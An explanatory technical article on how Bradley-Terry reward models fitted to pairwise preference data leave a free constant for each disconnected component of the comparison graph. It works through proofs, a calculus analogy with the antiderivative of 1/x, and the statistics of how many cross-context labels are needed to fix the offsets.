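# Comparing learned rewards across disconnected parts of a preference dataset

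## Pairwise preferences, scores and the comparison graph

A reward model is a function, today usually a neural network, that assigns a number to a piece of behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour that people prefer. Developers fit it to a limited number of human judgements, then use it in place of human judges to train another system, because asking people to grade everything that system does would cost too much. This general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers have used some version of it to train most large language models.

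The judgements are usually comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. Some datasets hold rankings of several responses or numerical ratings instead, but pairwise comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit well into probabilistic models of choice. They are also easier for annotators. In an example from Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still confidently pick the safer or more accurate of two.

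Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that developers typically build the reward model by attaching a small output layer to a language model so that it produces a single number. The network reads the prompt with each response separately and gives each response a score. Training then adjusts the network so that the preferred response tends to score higher.

Developers use the finished score to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses. They also use it for best-of-n, which means sampling n responses to one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. A third use is filtering training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies pooled selection, which combines responses to many prompts and keeps, for example, the top-scoring 30 percent. Unlike best-of-n, pooled selection compares responses to different prompts, which the annotators never did.

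### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Give each competitor $i$ a score $r_i$, which may be any real number. The model then takes the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ to be

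$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which equals one half at zero and approaches 1 as its argument grows. Two items with equal scores are therefore equally likely to be preferred, and when the gap is large, the higher-scoring item is preferred with probability close to 1.

Suppose two responses have scores 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the first response wins about 73 comparisons in 100. If the scores were 102 and 101, the difference would still be 1, so the prediction would be the same.

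Fitting the model means looking for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If comparison $k$ had winner $w_k$ and loser $l_k$, and the labels are independent of one another given the scores, the log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r) = \sum_k \log \sigma(r_{w_k} - r_{l_k}).$$

Reward-model training minimises the negative of this sum, usually averaged over the dataset. A single win for a response with score 2 over a response with score 1 contributes log 0.73, or about −0.31, to the sum. Scores of 102 and 101 would contribute the same amount. If judges compare these two responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times, the likelihood is highest when the first score exceeds the second by log(73/27), or about 1. The labels therefore determine the difference between the scores but not their absolute values.

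As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score in the dataset therefore changes nothing. Statisticians fix this constant by convention, for example by requiring the scores to sum to zero or by setting one chosen score to zero. Even without a convention, a shift common to all items is harmless because it never changes which of two items scores higher. Problems arise when separate parts of the dataset can each shift by a different constant.

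This problem is separate from the ordinary problems of small samples. If an item wins every comparison it enters, the likelihood keeps rising as its score grows, so no finite score is best. Ford (1957) gave the exact condition for a unique finite solution, which Fang and colleagues restate: however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Reward-model data constantly break this condition, because most pairs receive a single label and so have a winner that never lost. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that the smoothness of neural networks helps keep the learned scores finite in practice. Repeated labels on the same pairs would also help if judges sometimes disagree, but no number of them would determine a constant that cancels out of every one of those comparisons. Such a constant is not identified. A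 quantity is identified if the probabilities that generate the data fix its value, so that no other value would fit unlimited data equally well.

### Three poems and three programs

Kaufmann and colleagues mention a dataset in which annotators compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. They call comparison across the two domains "not grounded". A small version of that dataset is enough to introduce the remaining terms.

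A preference dataset contains three poems about rain (A, B and C) written for one prompt, and three programs that sort a list (D, E and F) written for another. Annotators compare A with B, B with C, D with E, and E with F.

An *item* is whatever receives a score. Here it is a prompt together with a response, so the same response to two prompts makes two items. A *context* is the setting that items share. In this case it is the prompt, but elsewhere it may be a task domain or a robot's starting state. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses the term similarly and treats every preference as relative to a context. The *comparison graph* has one node for each item and an edge between any two items that someone compared. A *component* of the graph is a maximal set of items connected by paths of comparisons.

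The graph in the example has six nodes, four edges and two components, one with the poems and one with the programs. Nobody compared poem A with poem C, yet the labels do bear on that pair, because a path runs through B:

$$r_A - r_C = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C).$$

No path leads from A to D, so no such sum exists for a poem and a program. Two sets of scores show the consequence.

| Item | First set of scores | Second set of scores |
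|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 2 | 2 |
| Poem B | 1 | 1 |
| Poem C | 0 | 0 |
| Program D | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Program E | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Program F | −1 | 2 |

Under both sets of scores, A beats B with probability 0.73, B beats C with probability 0.73, D beats E with probability 0.73 and E beats F with probability 0.82. The two sets therefore have the same likelihood, whatever labels the annotators gave. But they differ in how poems compare with programs. In the first set, the best poem scores 0.5 higher than the best program, and the formula gives it a 62 percent chance of winning a direct comparison. In the second set, that chance is 8 percent.

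The constant 3 that separates the two columns is an *offset*, a constant that one can add to every score in one component, or to every score for one prompt, without changing any comparison within that component or prompt. Such offsets are typical, and *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) observes that one needs an extra condition for each component of the graph to determine the scores uniquely.

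Contexts and components coincide in this example, but they need not, because an item's context is set by the task and its component depends on which comparisons were made. A *cross-context label* is a preference between two items from different contexts. If an annotator judged program D better than poem A, that label would add an edge between the two halves of the graph and join all six items into a single component.

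### Why ordinary preference data fall into pieces

Real preference datasets resemble the example of poems and programs, but are much larger. In a same-prompt dataset, every edge connects two items with the same prompt. All items along a path therefore share a prompt, and no component can contain items from two prompts. This means each prompt with at least one comparison has at least one component of its own.

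A single prompt may supply more than one component. If a prompt has four responses and annotators compare only the first with the second and the third with the fourth, it supplies two. In the extreme case, each item appears in exactly one comparison, and $N$ items form $N/2$ components of two items each. One of the training sets that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use has 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated responses. If no response occurs in two of those pairs, the graph has 6,667 components.

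Zhao states as a proposition that, for same-prompt data, adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt $x$ to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. This allows a different constant for every prompt, whereas descriptions of the Bradley-Terry model often mention only one constant shared by all scores.

The Bradley-Terry model has a second well-known use in AI, in which this problem hardly arises. On a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, users see two anonymous responses to a prompt and vote for one, and the organisers use the votes to rank the language models that wrote them. The items being compared are the models themselves. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares the two uses. It cites arena data covering 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, and each model took part in over 26,000 of them on average.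 Only 8,385 pairings of 130 models are possible, so an even spread would have given each pairing about 200 votes. The project, now called Arena, has since reported more than 82 million votes in total.

Reward-model datasets often contain about $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ items. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the number of random comparisons that theory requires to estimate $N$ separate scores, which grows at least as fast as $N \log N$. Even if the comparisons are chosen carefully, $N/2$ of them cannot connect all the items when $N > 2$, because a connected graph on $N$ nodes needs at least $N - 1$ edges.

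Whether the comparison graph is connected depends on what counts as an item, even when the data are the same. A leaderboard can use a vote between two responses to one prompt as another comparison between the models that wrote them, which have already been compared many times. A reward model can be trained on the same vote, but the items are then the responses themselves, which may never appear in another comparison.

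Leaderboards can have the same problem. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) considers rankings of AI agents, where each entry combines a model with a scaffold, the software through which the model acts. Entries that share a model or a scaffold create paths for comparing the rest. An entry with no such link to the others cannot be placed in a common ranking with them.

A neural reward model computes all its scores from features of the text with one shared set of parameters, rather than fitting a separate free score to each of several thousand responses. This matters because *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) finds that a model with shared parameters can remain identifiable even on a disconnected graph.

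### The same question in reinforcement learning

Before preference-based reward learning was applied to chatbots, the items compared were pieces of behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and players of Atari games by showing people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asking which was better. Each clip shows a trajectory segment, a short sequence of observations and actions. The segment's score, which replaces $r_i$ in the Bradley-Terry formula, is the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. Christiano and colleagues found that people took hardly any longer to compare clips than single states, and that the clip comparisons were considerably more useful.

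Here the natural context is the starting state. The clips in these experiments generally began from different states, since the method did not assume that anyone could reset the simulator to a chosen state. The labels therefore routinely compared clips across contexts, although the researchers remark that this makes a human comparison harder to interpret. Only a single overall shift in the reward remained undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward at every step changes the totals of two clips of equal length by the same amount. The team therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero.

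Matters are different if people only compare trajectories that begin in the same state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the return of a trajectory as the discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every move from $s$ to $s'$. This operation is called potential shaping. Along an infinite trajectory from $s_0$ the added terms cancel in succession:

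$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every trajectory from $s_0$ gains or loses the same amount, so no comparison among them changes. Trajectories from another state shift by a different amount. This is the same offset as before, with one free constant for each starting state. Conversely, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the returns of all trajectories from a state $s$ rise by a constant $k$ only if the new reward comes from the old one by potential shaping with $\Phi(s) = -k$, apart from arbitrary changes to moves unreachable from $s$. For clips that stop after a second or two, the shift also depends on the last state.

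A robot choosing actions from its current state can ignore these constants. Someone who wants to know which of two starting states is better cannot, and someone comparing scored poems with scored programs has the same problem. For items with free scores, *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) states that if the items fall into two sets with no comparisons between them, there is "no basis for ranking" one set against the other. It traces the requirement of a connected graph to Kendall in 1955. A trained reward model still outputs a number for every item, say 2 for poem A and 1.5 for program D, so the question is whether we can meaningfully compare the best poem's score with the best program's.

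## Proof that each component has its own free constant

A *tabular model* gives every item its own free score, unrestricted by the item's text. We cannot use such a model to compare scores across components of the comparison graph. Even if annotators judged every compared pair so many times that their choices revealed the exact preference probability, the labels would determine the scores only up to a separate constant for each component.

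### The argument along paths

Giving each component its own constant, added to all of its rewards, never changes the fit, because the two items in any comparison belong to the same component and their rewards shift by the same amount.

It remains to show that no other change is possible. Suppose two sets of scores, $r$ and $r'$, give the same probability for every compared pair. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference:

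$$r_i - r_j = \log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{1 - P(i \succ j)}.$$

The two sets of scores therefore have the same difference along every edge. Let $h_i = r'_i - r_i$ be the amount by which they disagree about item $i$. If an edge joins $i$ and $j$, then $h_i = h_j$. Along a path through items $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_m$ this gives

$$h_{v_0} = h_{v_1} = \dots = h_{v_m}.$$

A path connects any two items in the same component, so $h$ has a single value throughout that component. No path leads from one component to another, so nothing forces their values to agree. With $k$ components $C_1, \dots, C_k$, the scores that fit the data are exactly

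$$r + c_1 \mathbf{1}_{C_1} + \dots + c_k \mathbf{1}_{C_k},$$

where the constants can be any real numbers and $\mathbf{1}_{C_m}$ is the vector with a 1 for each item in $C_m$ and a 0 for every other item.

The labels therefore allow the reward gap between a poem and a program to be any real number, so the predicted probability that the poem wins can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) likewise state in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that if a design never compares two groups, "no amount of data" can determine the ranking between them.

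The proof uses only one property of the logistic function, that it always increases. It therefore also applies to models that use a different increasing function, such as the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the cumulative normal function.

### Two tables with opposite rankings

Suppose annotators judge each of the four pairs in the poems-and-programs dataset 100 times. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times, D beats E 73 times and E beats F 82 times. Here are two possible score tables.

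| Item | Poems on top | Programs on top |
|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 2 | 2 |
| Poem B | 1 | 1 |
| Poem C | 0 | 0 |
| Program D | −0.5 | 5.5 |
| Program E | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Program F | −3 | 3 |

In both columns, A and B differ by 1, as do B and C, and D and E. Each of these pairs contributes $73 \log \sigma(1) + 27 \log \sigma(-1)$, or about −58.3, to the log-likelihood. E and F differ by 1.5, so that pair contributes $82 \log \sigma(1.5) + 18 \log \sigma(-1.5)$, or about −47.1. The total is −222.1 for both columns, which is within 0.01 of the highest possible value.

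But the two columns rank every pair of a poem and a program in opposite order. In the first column, the worst poem has a 62 percent chance of beating the best program, while in the second, the worst program has a 73 percent chance of beating the best poem. Someone who kept the top three of all six items would therefore keep only poems using the first column and only programs using the second.

### The incidence matrix and the graph Laplacian

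Linear algebra gives the same result in a form that is easier to count with. The incidence matrix $B$ has one row for each edge and one column for each item. Each row has a 1 for one of the two items compared, a −1 for the other, and zeros elsewhere. For the edges A–B, B–C, D–E and E–F,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

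Multiplying $B$ by either column of scores gives the same four differences: 1, 1, 1 and 1.5. In *Hodge Laplacians on Graphs*, Lim (2015) calls this operation the gradient of a function on a graph, by analogy with calculus.

The null space of $B$ is the set of vectors $h$ with $Bh = 0$. Adding such a vector to the scores leaves the difference along every edge unchanged. Each row of $Bh = 0$ is an equation setting the values of two neighbouring items equal, so by the path argument $h$ must be constant on each component. In the example, every such vector is a combination of $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$, and the null space has dimension 2.

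In general, when $n$ items form $k$ components, the data can determine $n - k$ independent reward differences, leaving one constant free in each component. If no response occurs twice in the 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs described earlier, each pair is its own component, so even unlimited labels on the same pairs would determine only 6,667 differences and leave 6,667 constants free.

A weighted sum of scores is identified exactly when its weights add up to zero within each component, because only then do all the constants cancel. The average poem score minus the average program score fails this test, since the weights on the poems add up to 1. But $(r_E - r_F) - (r_A - r_B)$ passes it, and equals 0.5 in both tables. The data therefore support comparing margins across domains, and here program E beats F by a wider margin than poem A beats B. However, these margins are in log-odds of winning, so they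 depend on how consistently people judge each kind of item as well as on how much better one item is.

Statisticians often work instead with the graph Laplacian, $L = B^\top B$. In the example it consists of two identical blocks, one for the poems and one for the programs:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} M & 0 \\ 0 & M \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

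For any vector $h$,

$$h^\top L h = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} (h_i - h_j)^2.$$

von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, uses this identity to prove that the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of components. If $Lh = 0$, the sum of squares is zero, so every term in it is zero and $h$ has the same value at both ends of each edge. The Laplacian therefore has the same null space as $B$. Weighting each edge by its number of comparisons makes no difference, as long as the weights are positive.

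Each block $M$ has eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, so $L$ has two zero eigenvalues. If annotators also compared A with D, the six items would form a single chain. The eigenvalues would then be 0, 0.27, 1, 2, 3 and 3.73, with only one zero.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, treat scores as voltages and comparisons as wires. The current in a wire depends on the difference in voltage between its ends, so raising every voltage by the same amount changes no current. If no wire connects two circuits, raising all the voltages in just one of them by the same amount also changes no current.

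### The antiderivative of 1/x

Calculus courses contain a well-known version of this problem. The textbook antiderivative of $1/x$ is $\ln|x| + C$, with a single constant. Leinster (2012), in *Reader Survey*, points out that this formula misses most of the antiderivatives. The general one is

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \ln|x| + C_1 & \text{if } x < 0, \\ \ln|x| + C_2 & \text{if } x > 0. \end{cases}$$

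The function $1/x$ is undefined at zero, so its domain consists of two separate pieces. If $F$ and $G$ are both antiderivatives of $1/x$, their difference $H = G - F$ has derivative zero. For two points $a$ and $b$ on the same piece, the mean value theorem gives $H(b) - H(a) = H'(t)(b - a)$ for some $t$ between them. Since $H'(t) = 0$, we get $H(a) = H(b)$. But the theorem requires $H$ to be defined at every point between $a$ and $b$. $H$ is undefined at zero, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the argument does not show that $H(-1) = H(1)$.

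Leinster explains that the functions with zero derivative are exactly the locally constant ones, meaning those that are constant on each connected piece of the domain. An antiderivative therefore has one free constant for each piece. The domain of $1/\cos x$ has infinitely many pieces, so its antiderivative has infinitely many constants. *The Dirac operator of a graph* (2013) also uses the term "locally constant" for functions in the null space of the difference operator on a graph.

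| | Calculus | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A function $F$ | The scores $r$ |
| Determined by the data | Its derivative | Differences along edges |
| Operator | $d/dx$ | The incidence matrix $B$ |
| Null space | Functions constant on each piece of the domain | Scores constant on each component |
| Free constants | Number of pieces | Number of components |

Both arguments involve finding the null space of an operator that takes differences. These differences are between arbitrarily close points in calculus and between neighbouring items on a graph.

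In the discussion below Leinster's post, Mark Meckes gives an example of subtracting across the gap. One antiderivative of $1/x^2$ is $-1/x$. Subtracting its value at −1 from its value at 1 gives −2 for the integral from −1 to 1, although $1/x^2$ is positive wherever it is defined. Different constants on the two sides could give any other finite number. Subtracting a program's score from a poem's score in a tabular model is the same mistake, but the result is not obviously wrong.

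### Where the analogy breaks down

The calculus argument begins with a function that we know exactly, whereas we have to estimate the difference $r_A - r_B$ from how often people chose A, using the Bradley-Terry formula. If A had won 70 of its 100 comparisons with B rather than 73, the estimated difference would be 0.85 rather than 0.99. Such errors accumulate along a path. More labels on the same pairs reduce these errors but provide no information about the offset between components.

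Inferred differences can also contradict one another. Every continuous function on an interval has an antiderivative, but on a graph with loops, scores can reproduce the differences only if the differences around each loop add up to zero. People who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A violate this condition. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) split such data into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. They give an example in which the preferences form a cycle through six items, although every triangle in the graph is consistent.

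When the comparisons are inconsistent, the fitted scores are a compromise among them. The likelihood still depends only on score differences within components, so each component still has its own free constant. Jiang and colleagues say that consistent comparisons determine the scores up to a single additive constant, which is correct if the graph is connected.

The graph is finite, so a computer can list its components from the planned comparisons alone. A developer can therefore count the free constants before paying for any labels.

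### Assumptions that tie the constants together

An extra assumption can remove the ambiguity. If we require the antiderivative of $1/x$ to be even, so that $F(-x) = F(x)$, then $\ln|x| + C_1 = \ln|x| + C_2$. This makes $C_1 = C_2$, and the gap $F(1) - F(-1)$ is 0. This value comes from the requirement, not the derivative. If we instead required $F(-x) = F(x) + 5$ for positive $x$, the derivative would be the same but the gap would be −5.

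The derivative can sometimes rule out evenness. Every even function has an odd derivative, and $1/x^2$ is not odd, so none of its antiderivatives is even. But the derivative can never confirm evenness, because it is the same for every pair of constants.

*log|x| + C revisited* (Shulman, 2025) ties the constants together with a different assumption, that the antiderivative is differentiable over the complex numbers. In the complex plane a path can go around zero, so the domain is connected and one constant is enough. The logarithm takes many values there, and following it from −1 to 1 along such a path changes it by an odd multiple of $i\pi$. Evenness also leaves a single constant and is consistent with the derivative $1/x$ at every nonzero real point, but it makes the difference between the values at −1 and 1 equal to 0.

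A and D tie if we assume that the best poem and the best program are equally good. D comes out 0.17 ahead if we assume instead that the average poem is as good as the average program, and 0.5 ahead if we assume that the worst of each are equally good. All three assumptions fit the labels equally well, so any support for one of them has to come from outside the comparisons. Computing poem and program scores from shared features, as a neural reward model does, introduces another assumption about how the two compare.

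### Normalising constraints

Most software for the Bradley-Terry model already imposes a condition on the scores. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (Wu, Junker and Niezink, 2022) recommends, of the two conventions mentioned earlier, making the scores sum to zero, because this minimises the total variance of the estimated scores. Fang and colleagues give the general rule that, for connected graphs, a single condition $b^\top r = 0$ is enough if the coefficients in $b$ do not add up to zero.

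A single condition is not enough for a disconnected graph. Subtracting the mean from each column of the earlier table gives two new sets of scores.

| Item | Poems on top, centred | Programs on top, centred |
|---|---|---|
| Poem A | 2.33 | −0.67 |
| Poem B | 1.33 | −1.67 |
| Poem C | 0.33 | −2.67 |
| Program D | −0.17 | 2.83 |
| Program E | −1.17 | 1.83 |
| Program F | −2.67 | 0.33 |

Both columns now sum to zero, apart from rounding. They still have the same likelihood and rank the two domains in opposite orders. The second column is the first with 3 subtracted from every poem's reward and 3 added to every program's. Any other number in place of 3 would also have kept the sum at zero.

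Removing $k$ constants takes $k$ conditions whose effects on the constants are linearly independent. This can be checked with a $k \times k$ matrix that has a row for each condition and a column for each component. Each entry is the sum of that condition's coefficients over that component. The conditions determine the scores uniquely if this matrix is invertible. Requiring all six scores to sum to zero gives the row $(3, 3)$, and requiring A and D to have equal scores gives $(1, -1)$. The determinant is −6, so these two conditions are enough.

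The usual sum-to-zero condition removes the shift common to all six items, which never affects a ranking. The condition $r_A = r_D$ instead fixes the gap between poems and programs, and leaves the common shift free. With $k$ components, the sum-to-zero condition therefore removes only the common shift and leaves $k - 1$ constants that can change a ranking.

Regularisation can hide these constants. Fang and colleagues note that a ridge penalty, which discourages large squared scores, guarantees a unique solution whatever the comparison outcomes. In a tabular model, each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount, which leaves their component's average unchanged. The penalty alone therefore determines that average, and it sets it to zero. Plain gradient descent started from zero also keeps every component's average at zero without a penalty.

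With a very weak penalty, the example gives scores close to 1, 0 and −1 for the poems and 1.17, 0.17 and −1.33 for the programs. Program D ranks highest only because the method gave both domains the same average. A user who sees only these scores cannot tell that the order of A and D came from the fitting method.

If a dataset contains groups that nobody compared with the rest, Wu and colleagues consider it more reasonable to analyse them separately. The alternative is to collect comparisons between the groups. An edge between two components merges them and removes one constant, so connecting $k$ components takes at least $k - 1$ new edges. If A beat D in 62 percent of an unlimited number of judgements, the gap between them would be 0.5, and every other gap between a poem and a program would follow by addition.

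## Statistical theory: how many cross-context labels fix an offset

If we knew exactly how often annotators prefer poem A to program D, we would know the offset between the two domains. But a developer can buy only a limited number of labels, and annotators do not always agree. For two components, a hundred or so cross-context labels often give a usable estimate. A tabular model of a typical reward-model dataset has a separate offset for every prompt, so it would need more cross-context labels than the total number of labels in the dataset.

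### One label gives an infinite estimate

Suppose annotators have judged each of the four original pairs 100 times, and one annotator then compares A with D and picks A. This comparison joins the two halves of the graph, so the gap $g = r_A - r_D$ is now identified.

But there is only one label, and it adds $\log \sigma(g)$ to the log-likelihood. This term is −0.31 when $g = 1$, −0.0067 when $g = 5$ and −0.00005 when $g = 10$. The likelihood keeps rising as the gap $g$ grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

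Ford's 1957 condition can be stated using a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if the graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any item to any other. It fails here because the single label provides an arrow from the poems to the programs, but no arrow leads back. Identification requires only that a path connect every pair of items when arrow direction is ignored. A finite estimate also requires that, however the items are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

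If two groups never meet, the likelihood does not depend on the offset between them, so infinitely many finite values fit equally well. If one group wins every meeting, the likelihood keeps increasing as the gap grows. Only the second case provides any evidence about which group is better. Writers often conflate the two. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Chatbot Arena, cites Ford for the claim that no maximum-likelihood estimate exists in either case.

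That evidence can be strong even when the estimate is infinite. If A wins all ten of its comparisons with D, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence bound on its chance of winning is 74 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05. We can be fairly sure that A is better, but we have no upper limit on the gap.

### The standard error of the offset

If A wins $W$ of $K$ comparisons with D, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on the offset is

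$$W \log \sigma(g) + (K - W) \log \sigma(-g).$$

Its maximum is at $\hat g = \log\frac{W}{K-W}$, which is finite if each item wins at least once. The second derivative is $-K p(1-p)$, where $p = \sigma(g)$ is the probability that A wins. The size of this curvature, $Kp(1-p)$, is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of $g$. For large $K$, the standard error of the estimate is one over its square root:

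$$\text{SE}(\hat g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{K p (1-p)}}.$$

If we already know the scores inside each component, every other gap between a poem and a program has the same standard error, because each equals $g$ plus a known constant.

| Chance that A wins | True gap | Standard error, 10 labels | Standard error, 100 labels | Chance that 10 labels all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
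| 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.008 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.18 | 1.01 | 0.90 |

The last column shows where the formula fails. When A wins 90 percent of the time, ten labels all agree in about 35 percent of cases, and the estimate is then infinite, so a standard error of 1.05 is misleading. With 100 labels, the chance that they all agree falls to about 3 in 100,000.

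Lopsided pairs are easier to rank than close ones, even though their standard error is larger. A gap of 2.20 with a standard error of 0.33 is more than six standard errors from zero. If the true gap is 0.5, it takes about 68 labels before the gap is twice its standard error. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes at least 400 labels for any pair.

Close pairs are still the best choice for measuring the offset, because $p(1-p)$ is largest when $p = 0.5$. Suppose A is better than D by 0.5 and better than F by 3. Comparing A with D then gives 0.235 units of information, and comparing A with F gives only 0.045. If the scores inside each domain are known, measuring the offset with A and F takes about five times as many labels as with A and D.

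### Effective resistance

In reality, we have to estimate the scores inside each component too, and those errors add to the error in the offset. Wu and colleagues show that when the scores sum to zero, their covariance matrix is approximately the pseudoinverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix is the graph Laplacian from the previous section, with each edge weighted by $n_{ij} p_{ij}(1 - p_{ij})$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of labels on the edge. Call it $L_w$. If $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 for item $i$ and zeros elsewhere, then for two items $i$ and $j$ in a connected graph

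$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) \approx (e_i - e_j)^\top L_w^{\dagger} (e_i - e_j).$$

In the circuit analogy from the previous section, the expression on the right is the effective resistance between two points of the circuit, which is the voltage difference needed to push one unit of current from one to the other (Chen, 2023, *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality*). Each wire's conductance is the weight of its edge, and its resistance is one divided by the conductance. Resistances add along a single path, and conductances add when wires run side by side.

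Suppose A and D have 10 labels, the other four pairs have 100 each, and A is better than D by 0.5.

| Edge | Labels | $p(1-p)$ | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C–B | 100 | 0.197 | 0.051 |
| B–A | 100 | 0.197 | 0.051 |
| A–D | 10 | 0.235 | 0.426 |
| D–E | 100 | 0.197 | 0.051 |
| E–F | 100 | 0.149 | 0.067 |

The only path from C to F uses all five edges. Its total resistance is 0.645, so the standard error of the gap between C and F is $\sqrt{0.645}$, or 0.80. The link between A and D accounts for two thirds of the variance.

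If a developer can collect 100 more labels, putting them all on A–D reduces the standard error from 0.80 to 0.51. Spreading them evenly over the other four edges reduces it only to 0.78, and even unlimited labels there could not bring it below 0.65. For a chain like this one, the best plan gives each edge a number of labels proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is nearly an even split. With that plan, the original 410 labels would have given a standard error of 0.56.

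A second link helps because the estimate can draw on comparisons through both links. Ten labels comparing C directly with F reduce the standard error of that gap from 0.80 to 0.53, while ten more labels on A–D reduce it only to 0.66. A second link also makes it possible to test the model, since the fitted scores can always reproduce the cross-context win rate exactly when there is only one link. If the offset estimated through A and D disagreed with the one estimated through C and F, that would suggest that no single constant describes how the domains compare.

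When no path connects two items, the effective resistance between them is infinite, but software may still report a finite number because a pseudoinverse exists even for a disconnected graph. Without the A–D labels, applying the formula to the poems and programs gives a standard error of about 0.24 for the gap between A and D. That figure would be correct only if we knew that the two domains had the same average score.

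### Many components

Joining $m$ components takes at least $m - 1$ links, and their arrangement matters as much as their number. Suppose 100 prompts each have one component, the scores inside each component are known, and every link has ten labels between equally good items, which gives it a resistance of 0.4. Joining the prompts with 99 links then takes 990 labels. If the links form a chain, the gap between the first and last prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{99 \times 0.4}$, or 6.3. If they instead connect one central prompt to each of the others, no gap has a standard error above $\sqrt{2 \times 0.4}$, or 0.89.

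Even the better design needs many labels at the scale of real preference data. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public dataset of judgements about helpful and harmless responses, as having 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 items. If no item appears twice, the graph has 160,000 components. Connecting them would take 159,999 links, and ten labels per link would require about 1.6 million cross-context labels, ten times the size of the original dataset. Each original pair would still have only one label, so the estimated gap within each pair would still be infinite.

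A few cross-context labels can therefore determine the offset between two domains only if all prompts in a domain share one offset. If each prompt has its own offset, a label comparing a poem with a program fixes only the relation between those two prompts.

### Results for general comparison graphs

The circuit formula is an approximation that applies when the set of items is fixed and there are many labels. Han and colleagues note that in this setting the estimates converge to the true scores if the graph is connected and the number of labels on every edge keeps growing. Similar results have been much harder to prove when the number of items also grows.

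*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) studies designs in which every edge has $k$ labels. It proves that the relative error of its least-squares method scales as $\sqrt{\Omega/k}$, where $\Omega$ is a resistance of the graph, and that no method can do much better. These results hold for large enough $k$, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how unequal the items are.

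One example joins two star-shaped graphs at their centres. An earlier bound, based on the graph's eigenvalues, grew as $n^{1.5}$ with the number of items $n$. The resistance bound does not grow with $n$, because the path between any two items has at most three edges. A single link between two large groups is therefore not a problem in itself if it has as many labels as the other edges, but it becomes the main source of error if it has far fewer.

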